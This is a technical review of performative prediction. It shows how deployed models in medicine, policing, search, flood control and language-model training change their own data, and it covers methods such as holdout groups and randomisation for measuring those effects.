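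Self-fulfilling predictions are perhaps more worrying because they can hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It treats only those whom a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

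Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 60% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive for six months. Without treatment, only 30% of the fast group do. If the new policy withholds treatment from the fast group, overall survival falls from 55% to 45%. But the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor (counting ties as half), rises from 0.55 to 0.65, because harming the group that was already worse off makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

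A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would reveal a change, because the model still predicts 50% survival for a group in which 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove in their setting that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes and so is useless for treatment decisions. But retraining would remove the mismatch. The new model would predict 30%, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 30% would survive. The model would then be well calibrated on current data and performatively stable, but it would still be harmful.

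Someone monitoring only the AUC might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a useful model. If doctors use a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and successfully treat them, the difference in heart attack rates between high-risk and low-risk people shrinks and the AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful models could raise AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

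### Strong feedback and sudden responses

Feedback on a large platform may be too strong for the convergence theorem. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can still make retraining converge. If the site adds δθ² to its squared error, the update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{10+\varepsilon\,\theta_t}{1+\delta}$$

which converges when the size of ε is below 1 + δ. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 1, the predictions run 5, 8, 9.8 and so on towards 12.5.

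Visitors watch for 25 minutes when the site predicts 12.5. This error may not matter if the site only needs to rank clips by quality and feedback is the same for every clip, because the final predictions are then proportional to quality. But clips with stronger feedback can overtake better ones. Without feedback, people would watch one clip for 10 minutes and another for 8. With feedback, the first ends up with a prediction of 5 and the second, with ε = 0.5, ends up with 5.33. Hardt notes that the stable predictions need not match the underlying quality when feedback varies between items.

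The sensitivity condition also requires that a small change in the model produce a small change in the world. This can fail when people act on a prediction only if it passes a cut-off. Suppose a dam operator releases water whenever the forecast probability of a flood is above one half. The release always prevents the flood, and without it the valley always floods. A forecast of 0 leads to a flood, so retraining on the latest outcome gives a forecast of 1. The operator then releases water and prevents the next flood, so retraining returns the forecast to 0, and the forecasts alternate forever. This adapts Perdomo and colleagues' example of a problem with no stable model.

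Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by allowing a random mixture of models. They use low-regret algorithms, whose average loss over time is hardly higher than that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. Choosing at random among the models such an algorithm has deployed is approximately stable, however the population responds. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, has low regret if the loss is strongly convex. Their result also covers ordinary squared error with several inputs, which the original theorem covers only if the developer adds a penalty.

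At the dam, retraining on all past outcomes brings the forecast close to one half. The forecast then alternates between exactly one half and slightly above, so the valley floods every other time. No fixed forecast would have had a much lower loss on those outcomes, but a constant forecast of 1 would have prevented every flood and so received the worst possible score. Stability does not prevent floods, because the loss measures forecast error rather than flood damage.

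Farina and Perdomo argue that cut-offs often break the smoothness assumption in practice. They cite Wisconsin schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating fell just below a cut-off could receive extra help, and were much more likely to graduate than students just above it. This shows that individual outcomes can jump at a cut-off, but the population may still respond smoothly if scores are well spread out, because a small change in the model then moves only a few students across the cut-off. The assumption fails more clearly when one forecast controls one large decision, or when many people have the same score.

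Finding a stable mixture may still require many deployments, each of which exposes people to an untested model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses this problem with a method for convex losses that also allows sudden responses to the deployed model.

### Memory, other models and outside change

The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the resulting distribution also depend on the population's current state. For example, some groups may take longer than others to learn how a new lending model works and adapt to it. They give conditions under which retraining still converges to a point near an optimal model.

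Memory makes short trials misleading. Suppose the site raises its prediction by 10 minutes and ε = 0.5, but visitors' habits move only halfway towards their final level each month. A one-month trial would show an increase of 2.5 minutes, although the eventual increase is 5 minutes.

The assumption of a single deployer fails wherever several companies' models affect the same people, as in navigation and online advertising. Suppose two video sites predict how long the same viewers will watch, and the viewers watch for 10 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂ minutes, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the sites' predictions. Each site's predictions would converge if the other site kept its prediction fixed, because 0.6 is below 1. If both start from the same prediction and retrain together, their combined feedback is 1.2 and the predictions grow without limit. A company that measured only its own influence would wrongly conclude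 that retraining was safe.

Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that several models predicting the same outcome can move from stability to instability and then to chaos if they update too aggressively. Under other conditions, the models reach a stable and optimal solution. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures also work with several deployers and with memory, but only in the sense that each deployer's models fit the resulting data.

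Outside change can occur alongside feedback. Suppose the 10 minutes in the video example rise by 1 each time the model is retrained. Without feedback, the prediction is always 1 minute too low, because it comes from the previous round. With ε = 0.5, it settles at 2 minutes too low, because each extra minute of interest eventually leads to two extra minutes of watching. Self-fulfilling feedback therefore amplifies an outside shift, which makes the two causes harder to separate in the recorded data. Hardt proves that if feedback stays weak enough, the effect of the starting model fades away with retraining even in a changing world, but retraining may never settle on one model.

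### Learning from people who react

Much of this theory assumes that the developer can retrain on the whole population. In practice, a company may test a model on some users and then release it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well results from such a sample carry over to the population if the sample, the population or both react to the predictions.

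Upper limits on the error grow with the share of the sample that reacts. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite. For example, drivers in a trial might follow a new navigation app's advice and confirm its forecasts, while drivers elsewhere might avoid the recommended roads. The app would look accurate in the trial and then fail elsewhere.

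Retraining on the same group of people as they react can loosen the guarantee further. The part of the limit due to their reactions grows exponentially with the number of rounds of retraining if the combined sensitivity of the model and the population is above a threshold, and stays bounded if it is below. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. For example, a job centre that helps more people find work also changes more of the data it would use to predict who needs help.

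German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 illustrate the limits. Within 14 days, 1,816 of these people, about 3%, had changed in at least one recorded characteristic. Treating these changes as reactions to a model gives a 95% guarantee that the error on the population is at most 0.30 higher than the training error. Of this 0.30, 0.29 comes from the reactions and 0.01 from the limited sample size.

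That guarantee is weak because the error is measured by logistic loss, and a model that gives everyone a 50% chance scores only 0.69. The records also contain no actual predictions, so the changes may have had nothing to do with a model. Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, and it does not measure how badly a deployed system would generalize.

They advise keeping the initial model, which has the tightest guarantee, and using the later data to estimate how strongly the population will react. The initial model may not be the most accurate, however. In the video example with ε = 0.5, the first trained model predicts 10 minutes, but visitors watch for 15. Repeated retraining removes this error because the site can observe everyone it affects.

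### Unsuitable losses and missing outcomes

Developers know the training loss because they choose it, but it may lack properties the theorems need. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which is more natural because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. Rodemann and colleagues note that this approach avoids the convexity condition but requires stronger assumptions about how the population responds.

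Retraining can also work where the theorem doesn't apply. ICLR Blogposts reports an experiment with credit data in which a small neural network reached a stable point even though its loss was not convex. The applicants' reactions followed a formula chosen for the experiment, so the result is limited evidence about real borrowers.

Missing outcomes are a more basic problem, because retraining can't correct an error that never appears in the data. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose its model wrongly rates a group of reliable applicants as risky, and the bank refuses them all. The next training set will then contain no repayment records for that group, so the new model has to extrapolate to them and may rate them as risky again. Retraining may return the same model every year, and its predictions may be excellent for people who received loans but still wrong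 for the group the bank refuses.

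## Deployed systems observed to change their own data

Studies of deployed systems rarely observe a whole feedback loop, from a model's output through people's behaviour to the next round of training. Most measure one step and simulate or infer the others.

### Search rankings and clicks

A search engine can use clicks to judge which results people find useful. But people tend to click on whatever is at the top, so the ranking affects the data that would be used to improve it. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect with a browser extension that 85 volunteers installed.

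Whenever a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random and showed the results. It left some pages unchanged. On others, it swapped two of the top three results, hid adverts and shopping boxes, or did both. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each volunteer's first four days and any clicks where the extension could not reliably identify the results, which left 45,625.

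Google's top result had a click rate of 43% in its normal place and 24% when swapped with the second result. It lost more than half its clicks when moved to third place. Because the extension chose the arrangement at random, these losses come from the result's position, not the quality of the page.

Whichever result was placed first got the most clicks in every arrangement. An engine that ranked pages by raw clicks would therefore tend to keep its initial order, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings they tried as close to performatively stable. Quality still mattered, since the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in the top position than other results did when placed there.

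The experiment is strong evidence that rankings change clicks, but it did not include retraining. It also treated each search as independent of earlier ones. If Google made a bad ranking permanent, users might learn to look further down the page, and the effect could shrink. The researchers had personally contacted the volunteers, though the European Commission had reported a similar loss in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places.

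Position affects clicks much less for adverts than for search results. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an observational study in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, or 21% of the second slot's average. Moving Google's top result from second place back to first raised its click rate by about 79%. Developers can't safely use an estimate of feedback strength from one part of a page for another.

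A model's data can also change because of another system on the same platform. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) describes an example. Google Flu Trends estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches, and it consistently overestimated cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related queries to people who did not have flu. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact and has much less support than a randomised experiment would provide.

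### Predictive policing

Some police forces use software to choose which areas to patrol. If officers record more crime wherever they patrol, and the software learns from those records, it may keep sending them back to the same places.

Lum and Isaac simulated how a predictive policing system can change its own data, using drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system. Two areas of the city had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest, although drug use was spread much more evenly according to estimates based on a national health survey. The researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and added 20% to the recorded crime wherever it sent police. The algorithm then predicted that crime would be increasingly concentrated in those places. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop could develop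 but not how strong it is in a real city.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines whether a single officer visits area A or area B. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too. If x is A's current share of the balls, and λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime on a visit, A's expected share of the new balls is

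$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A+(1-x)\lambda_B}$$

Suppose the chance of finding crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour. B then gets 52.4% of the new balls, so its share of the urn grows. The officer therefore visits B more often and finds more crime there. The ratio of B to A among new balls is always 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn, so B's share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B, even though A has almost as much crime. If the two rates are equal, the final split depends on the starting records and on luck.

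Including crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback loop, because residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues compared two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Patrols split in proportion to these rates would send 56.7% of officers to the first area. When the urn model used only crimes that police discovered, it eventually sent all officers there. When it gave equal weight to residents' reports, the final share was about 60%, according to their formula. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports alone do not eliminate the error, though in this case the reports remove most of it. The calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate, which is doubtful.

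The proposed correction discards some of the crimes that police discover. If police make 90% of their visits to A, the software keeps only 10% of the crimes they discover there and 90% of those they discover in B. The two areas then contribute records in proportion to their crime rates. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected predictions varied a lot between runs but centred roughly on the right split.

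In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) also noted that Lum and Isaac's study did not involve actual predictions. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used crime reports much like those PredPol uses. She added that if police find extra crime where the software sends them, even a representative record will become unrepresentative. Lum seems right that the mechanism is general, but the urn model shows that its strength depends heavily on the choice of data, which supports PredPol's decision to avoid drug crime.

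The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the trial to study arrests. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. The map came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, not from arrests.

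The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the target boxes and days when it did not. On the algorithm's days, total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. The algorithm's boxes also contained more crime, and arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

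If the algorithm had trained on arrests, its data would have included about twice as many from its own boxes as from the analysts'. Training on reported crime avoided this. But the trial was not designed to detect a loop that builds up over months. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same division, so both added to the same crime history. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, who might share its biases. The Markup notes that the research came from PredPol's founders.

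Patrols can also make a crime prediction wrong by preventing the crime. Brantingham and colleagues report that, at the average amount of patrolling, crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) used quirks in how one large urban jurisdiction assigned its patrol boxes to show that the extra police presence reduced serious property crime.

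A randomised trial of predictive policing software in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. This suggests that software can direct patrols without much effect on the crime it predicts. The trial does not show whether officers recorded more crime where they patrolled, the effect that drives runaway feedback in simulations.

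### Medical risk scores

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give medical examples of self-negating and self-fulfilling predictions. A hospital may offer extra follow-up to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, and if the follow-up works, fewer of them return. The self-fulfilling case is one in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, which makes their deaths more likely.

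Retraining can undo the benefit in the first example. Suppose 30% of a high-risk group would normally return to hospital, and follow-up cuts this to 15%. A model retrained on the new records predicts a 15% risk for these patients. If the hospital offers follow-up only above a predicted risk of 20%, it will stop offering it to this group, and their readmission rate will return to 30%. The new model describes the recent data correctly, but the hospital needs to know the risk without follow-up.

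Some doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare such patients aggressive treatment that is unlikely to help. The first step of a self-fulfilling loop therefore occurs in practice, but this example does not show that the score has harmed anyone. The paper's evidence for harm comes from proofs and simulations.

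Hospital data would also be hard to interpret, because a model's AUC can rise or fall after deployment whether the model helps patients or harms them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which change indicates harm, depending on who was treated before deployment and who is treated when the model is in use.

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
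| Nobody | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | harm | benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | benefit | harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | benefit | harm |
| Everybody | Patients with a good outlook | harm | benefit |

In the second row, low-risk patients lose a treatment they used to receive. If it had been helping them, their risk rises towards that of the high-risk group and the model separates the two groups less well, so a falling AUC means harm. If the treatment had been hurting them, their risk falls and the AUC rises. The table assumes nothing else changed at the hospital. It omits the model's accuracy on historical records because a very accurate model can still lead doctors to treat the wrong patients.

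### Models trained on model output

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, which now includes a great deal of writing by language models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and his co-authors warned that this could degrade later models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes model collapse as a gradual decline in performance when generative models train repeatedly on their own output, mainly because each round loses some information about the real data.

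Rare items in the data are the most likely to be lost when models train on other models' output. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text, and each model learns its word frequencies from 1,000 words that the previous model wrote. There is a 37% chance that the first model's sample won't contain the word. A model trained on that sample will never use it, and later models can't recover it.

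This example assumes that each new dataset replaces the old one. Matthias Gerstgrasser and his co-authors replied, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), that collapse does not occur if the synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data. To see why replacement matters, suppose each model estimates only an average, and let v be the variance of the sampling error in one batch of data. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, every generation adds a new error, and after k generations the variance is kv.

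If the data accumulate instead, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the pool. Its error moves the average by 1/k as much and adds only v/k² to the variance. The total is

$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v\approx 1.64\,v$$

After ten generations, the variance is 10v with replacement and about 1.55v with accumulation, even though only a tenth of the accumulated data is original. Data still degrade with accumulation, but only up to a limit.

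*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* distinguishes this growing error from related problems, such as a loss of variety and the amplification of flaws that earlier models introduced. Its result is therefore reassuring about one form of collapse but less informative about the others. It also does not establish what happens when people select which outputs to keep, as they often do before publishing text.

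In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much model output on the web is available for training. They ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots in Common Crawl, an open archive that developers often use for training data. They corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when almost no text came from language models.

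An estimated 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33% among English-only pages and 17% among pages with no English. It was 29.5% among .com pages and about 6% among .gov and .edu pages.

Visokay and colleagues measured how much AI text is on the web but did not test whether it harms later models. Their 24% figure includes human writing edited with AI, and developers filter web text before training on it. Web data also accumulates more than it is replaced, because Common Crawl has archived pages since 2008 and developers can still use the older ones.

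Old pages don't cover events after 2022, however, so developers also need newer text, and AI-written text is hard to filter out of it. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15% of the AI text in a benchmark of languages other than English. Developers could reduce the share of AI text by relying more on government and university pages, but the training data would then represent human writing less well, because it would leave out much of what small businesses and ordinary people write.

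### Coding activity and finished software

AI coding tools have changed the relation between how much code people write and how much software they finish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group was also using AI without leaving a public trace.

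Developers who used all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions for users). Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as code review. When they applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI, commits rose by about 23%. Some of the measured increase may therefore reflect developers adopting new tools during busy periods, but probably not most of it.

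Suppose that, before these tools existed, someone had trained a model to predict releases from commits, for example to forecast a company's output. The table applies the estimated effects to a team that used to make 100 commits for every 10 releases.

| Tools in use | Commits | Releases | Releases per 100 commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Autocomplete | 136 | 11 | 8.1 |
| Autocomplete and agents | 280 | 13 | 4.6 |

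The old model would predict 28 releases from 280 commits, more than twice the actual 13. Retraining it when programmers had only autocomplete would have lowered the prediction only to about 23. This is a conditional shift, because the same number of commits now leads to fewer releases.

The forecasting error is an inference, since Demirer and colleagues did not test a forecasting model. The ratios in the table are also rough, because the release estimates include only developers who had published releases shortly before adopting a tool (2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users in the sample). Some releases may also have come after the 30 weeks the study covers.

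Coding tools caused this shift, not the forecasting model, so it is not a case of performative prediction in the strict sense. But if the companies that make those tools train later models on public code and treat commits as a sign of useful work, they will be relying on a relationship that their own products have changed.

### Rivers and flood defences

Fybish and Susnjak name weather prediction as a field where feedback loops are less common, but flood forecasts are an exception if a dam operator acts on them. Suppose a storm would normally produce a peak flow of 500 cubic metres per second. The model forecasts this peak, so the operator makes room in the reservoir beforehand, and the gauge below the dam records only 350. If a hydrologist retrains the model on this record without including the reservoir's operation as an input, the model will predict 350 for such storms. If the reservoir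 is full when the next such storm arrives, the forecast will be 150 too low.

A levee keeps out small floods, which encourages people to build on the land behind it. Geographers call this the levee effect. A damage model trained on floods from before the levee would then underestimate the damage from a larger flood that overtops it, because more houses now stand in the flood's path. The model contributed to this shift if the town built the levee because of the model's forecasts.

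## Separating a model's own effect from outside change

Suppose 30% of a hospital's high-risk patients used to return within a month of going home, but a year after the hospital adopts a risk model, only 20% do. If a new drug caused the drop, the hospital should retrain the model to predict 20%. If the drop came from follow-up appointments prompted by the model, these patients still have a 30% risk without follow-up, and retraining would hide that. The hospital's records could look the same in both cases.

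### When past data can't separate the two

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang work out in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* when past records can reveal a prediction's effect. They assume that the outcome Y depends on both the inputs X and the prediction Ŷ:

$$Y = g(X,\hat{Y}) + \text{noise}$$

Most deployed models calculate predictions from inputs by a fixed rule, so people with the same inputs always get the same prediction. The records therefore never show what happens when people with the same inputs get different predictions. Three researchers have proved that, without further assumptions, no amount of such data can determine a prediction's effect.

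For example, pupils tend to do better when their teachers expect more of them. Suppose a school predicts exam scores by doubling an earlier test mark x, and each predicted point adds half a point to the actual score:

$$Y = 2x + 0.5\,\hat{Y}, \qquad \hat{Y} = 2x$$

In the records, Y is always 3x. An analyst could conclude that predictions have no effect and Y = 3x, or that predictions fully determine the outcome and Y = 1.5Ŷ. If the school switches to a model that predicts a score of only x, a pupil with a mark of 10 will score 25, but the first theory gives 30 and the second gives 15. The mark and the prediction play the same roles here as temperature and energy in the evaporation example.

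Recording the predictions is necessary, but using them as an input can make a model less accurate. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang added simulated feedback to census data on income and trained a second model that received the first model's predictions as an extra input. When those predictions were a fixed linear function of the other inputs, the second model attributed the whole outcome to them. After a new predictor replaced the first model, the second model did worse than one that ignored predictions.

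### Conditions that make the effect measurable

The most reliable solution is randomness. If the school adds a small random amount to each prediction, pupils with the same mark get different predictions, and the differences in their scores reveal the effect. If the added amount has standard deviation s and other influences on the score have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the estimated effect from n pupils is roughly

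$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

With σ = 1, s = 0.1 and 200,000 people, the number in most of the census tests, this is about 0.02. Halving the randomness quadruples the number of people needed for the same precision.

Adding a little noise to the predictions was enough in the census tests, but those tests simulated a linear effect. A school that varies its predictions by a point or two can't learn what would happen if it lowered them by ten unless it assumes the effect stays proportional. The general proof covers only new models whose predictions the randomized model could also have made.

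Cut-offs can replace randomness if the inputs and the prediction affect the outcome separately and the direct effect of the inputs is smooth. Any jump in outcomes at the cut-off must then come from the prediction, as with the Wisconsin students just below the threshold for extra help. Without the assumption of separate effects, this comparison shows the prediction's effect only for people near the cut-off.

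The last condition is that the deployed model is more complicated than the direct relation between inputs and outcome. If the school predicts x² + x, scores follow 2.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that the mark's direct effect is a straight line can attribute the curve to the predictions. But the same scores would appear if predictions had no effect and the mark's direct effect were curved, and few analysts will know enough about pupils to rule this out.

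Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, use outside shocks to estimate a recommender's effect on its users. Suppose two people watched equally many cryptocurrency videos this week, but one watched more last week because the price of Bitcoin rose. A recommender that smooths its suggestions over time will offer that person more such videos, even if its rule contains no randomness. Comparing what the two people watch next week then shows the effect of the suggestions. Shocks in two consecutive periods are enough if the platform responds to them sufficiently, but a shock in only one period generally isn't. The method also assumes that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and suggestions. A lasting interest in Bitcoin would break this assumption and be mistaken for the recommender's influence.

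Observational methods can fail badly when their assumptions are wrong. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) compared observational estimates with the results of four randomized experiments on Twitter. The observational estimates were all poor, and all but one had the wrong sign. They relied on users choosing a feature for themselves, so they don't directly test the cut-off or shock methods. They are still a good reason to prefer an experiment where one is possible.

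Operators also need to record what people did in response to a model's predictions. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools dropout scores from 2012 to 2023 but did not systematically collect data on the help that followed. Without that data, even an unbiased estimate of the scores' effect would not show which kind of help worked.

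### What climate emulators contribute

The ACE2 emulators had the same problem as the school, because ocean temperature and carbon dioxide rose together in their training data. Clark and colleagues fixed it by varying carbon dioxide independently in a simulator, and their comparison showed that more data of the usual kind is a poor substitute. Randomizing a deployed system's predictions likewise makes them vary independently of outside change, and the simplest way to do this is to withhold them from a random group.

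Abrupt changes also helped the emulator learn how long a response takes. Emulators trained without the randomized simulations moved the stratosphere to its new temperature almost immediately after carbon dioxide changed, although this should take on the order of a week. Similarly, an operator could measure how quickly people react by switching predictions on and off, if each period is long enough for people to react.

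Climate modellers treat carbon dioxide as an input. Fybish and Susnjak note that climate forecasts can inform policies that then affect the environment. If a projection of severe warming under high emissions leads governments to cut emissions, the projection may still be correct, because it described only what would happen if emissions were high. A hospital can similarly predict each patient's risk with and without follow-up. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a readmission model of this kind as its main example.

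### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of people for whom the operator does not use the model. Suppose a hospital withholds the model's scores from the doctors of some randomly chosen patients and later works out which of those patients would have counted as high-risk. If 27% of these high-risk patients return, compared with 20% of those whose doctors saw the scores, then outside changes lowered the rate by 3 points, from 30% to 27%, and the model lowered it by another 7.

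Ordinary accuracy checks would be misleading here. If 30 of 100 flagged patients would have returned without follow-up, and follow-up prevents half of those returns, only 15 return, so the model appears to have raised 85 false alarms instead of 70. Feng and colleagues consider randomizing follow-up as one way to collect better data. This removes the bias from doctors choosing whom to treat, but not the bias that arises if doctors consult the model only about difficult cases.

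Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose retraining only on the holdout group. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace it, because doctors selected them partly for their low scores. The total cost of holding out n people from a population of N is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where k₁ is the average cost for someone without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for someone whose score comes from a model trained on n people. A larger group improves the model but leaves more people without its help.

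They illustrate this with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout size is 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A second method gives 13,313, but the expected total number of cases differs by only 8 out of about 8,170, so the exact size matters little. These estimates use synthetic data designed to resemble the original patients.

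Figures from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia in the holdout group, depending on which of two slightly different baseline rates is used. Among the other women, the score would prevent some 600 to 1,200 cases compared with having no score. The researchers argue that holding no one out can be less ethical, because everyone then receives a worse score as the population changes. This argument is strong for mild conditions such as tooth decay but weaker when going without a score could kill someone. The researchers accept that a hospital may then have to use a less accurate model.

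Doctors may also learn how the score works and use that knowledge on patients in the holdout group, which would make the model's effect look smaller. Assigning each doctor to only one group helps. The guarantees also require that risks change slowly between updates, so a sudden disaster could make the latest model wrong until a new holdout group provides new data.

### Staged release and built-in randomness

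In a staged release, the operator gives the model to different groups at different times, preferably in random order. The groups still waiting serve as a temporary holdout. This is easier to justify than a permanent holdout because everyone eventually gets the model, but the comparison ends once they do. If people's habits change slowly, a comparison over a short wait will also miss part of the effect.

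People can also affect each other, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that an effect measured on individuals may then not carry over to the population. Suppose a navigation app sends drivers down a side road, and the delay there grows by 2 minutes for each 10% of the city's drivers who follow the app. A trial on 10% of drivers would delay everyone on that road by 2 minutes. Users and non-users would have the same delay, so the app would seem harmless, but a full release would add 20 minutes. Releasing the app to whole cities in random order would reveal the delay, but a few dozen cities give much less precise estimates than thousands of drivers.

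Chatbots and recommenders already make random choices, and these can serve as experiments without a separate trial. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose logging at least one response the system could have shown but didn't, along with its probability relative to the one it showed. A company could then estimate whether friendlier answers make people use a chatbot for longer, even though the chatbot is friendlier to some users than to others.

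Generating the second response doubles the cost of model calls compared with logging only the first response's probability, though a company can generate it later for a sample of conversations. The estimate combines the effect of friendliness with the effects of whatever else tends to accompany it in the chatbot's answers. It also compares answers from a system already in use, so it can't show how people would behave without the chatbot.

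### A detector for self-caused drift

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, designed a test called CheckerBoard for systems that receive cases continuously. It replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. For example, it might label everyone in one income band as creditworthy and everyone in the next as not, then swap the labels after 1,000 cases. If more people arrive from whichever band currently has the favourable label, the predictions are probably attracting them, because an outside trend would be unlikely to follow the swaps.

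In simulations with 100,000 cases each, longer periods between swaps made drift caused by the model itself easier to detect. When there was no such drift, CheckerBoard raised a false alarm in 0–20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues call its resistance to false alarms promising, but their statistical threshold should produce a false alarm in only about 1% of tests, so a 20% rate is a serious weakness.

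ADWIN, a standard drift detector that monitors the inputs, beat CheckerBoard at all but the weakest level of feedback when paired with a model that caused drift, but it can't distinguish self-caused drift from any other kind. DDM, another standard detector, monitors a model's errors. It missed the drift every time because self-fulfilling feedback need not increase errors and sometimes reduces them.

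CheckerBoard also worked well on real loan and drinking water data to which the researchers had added artificial feedback. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Nobody has yet shown that it works on naturally occurring feedback. It detects gradual changes in which cases arrive, so it would probably miss an immediate effect on outcomes, such as when follow-up appointments prevent readmissions.

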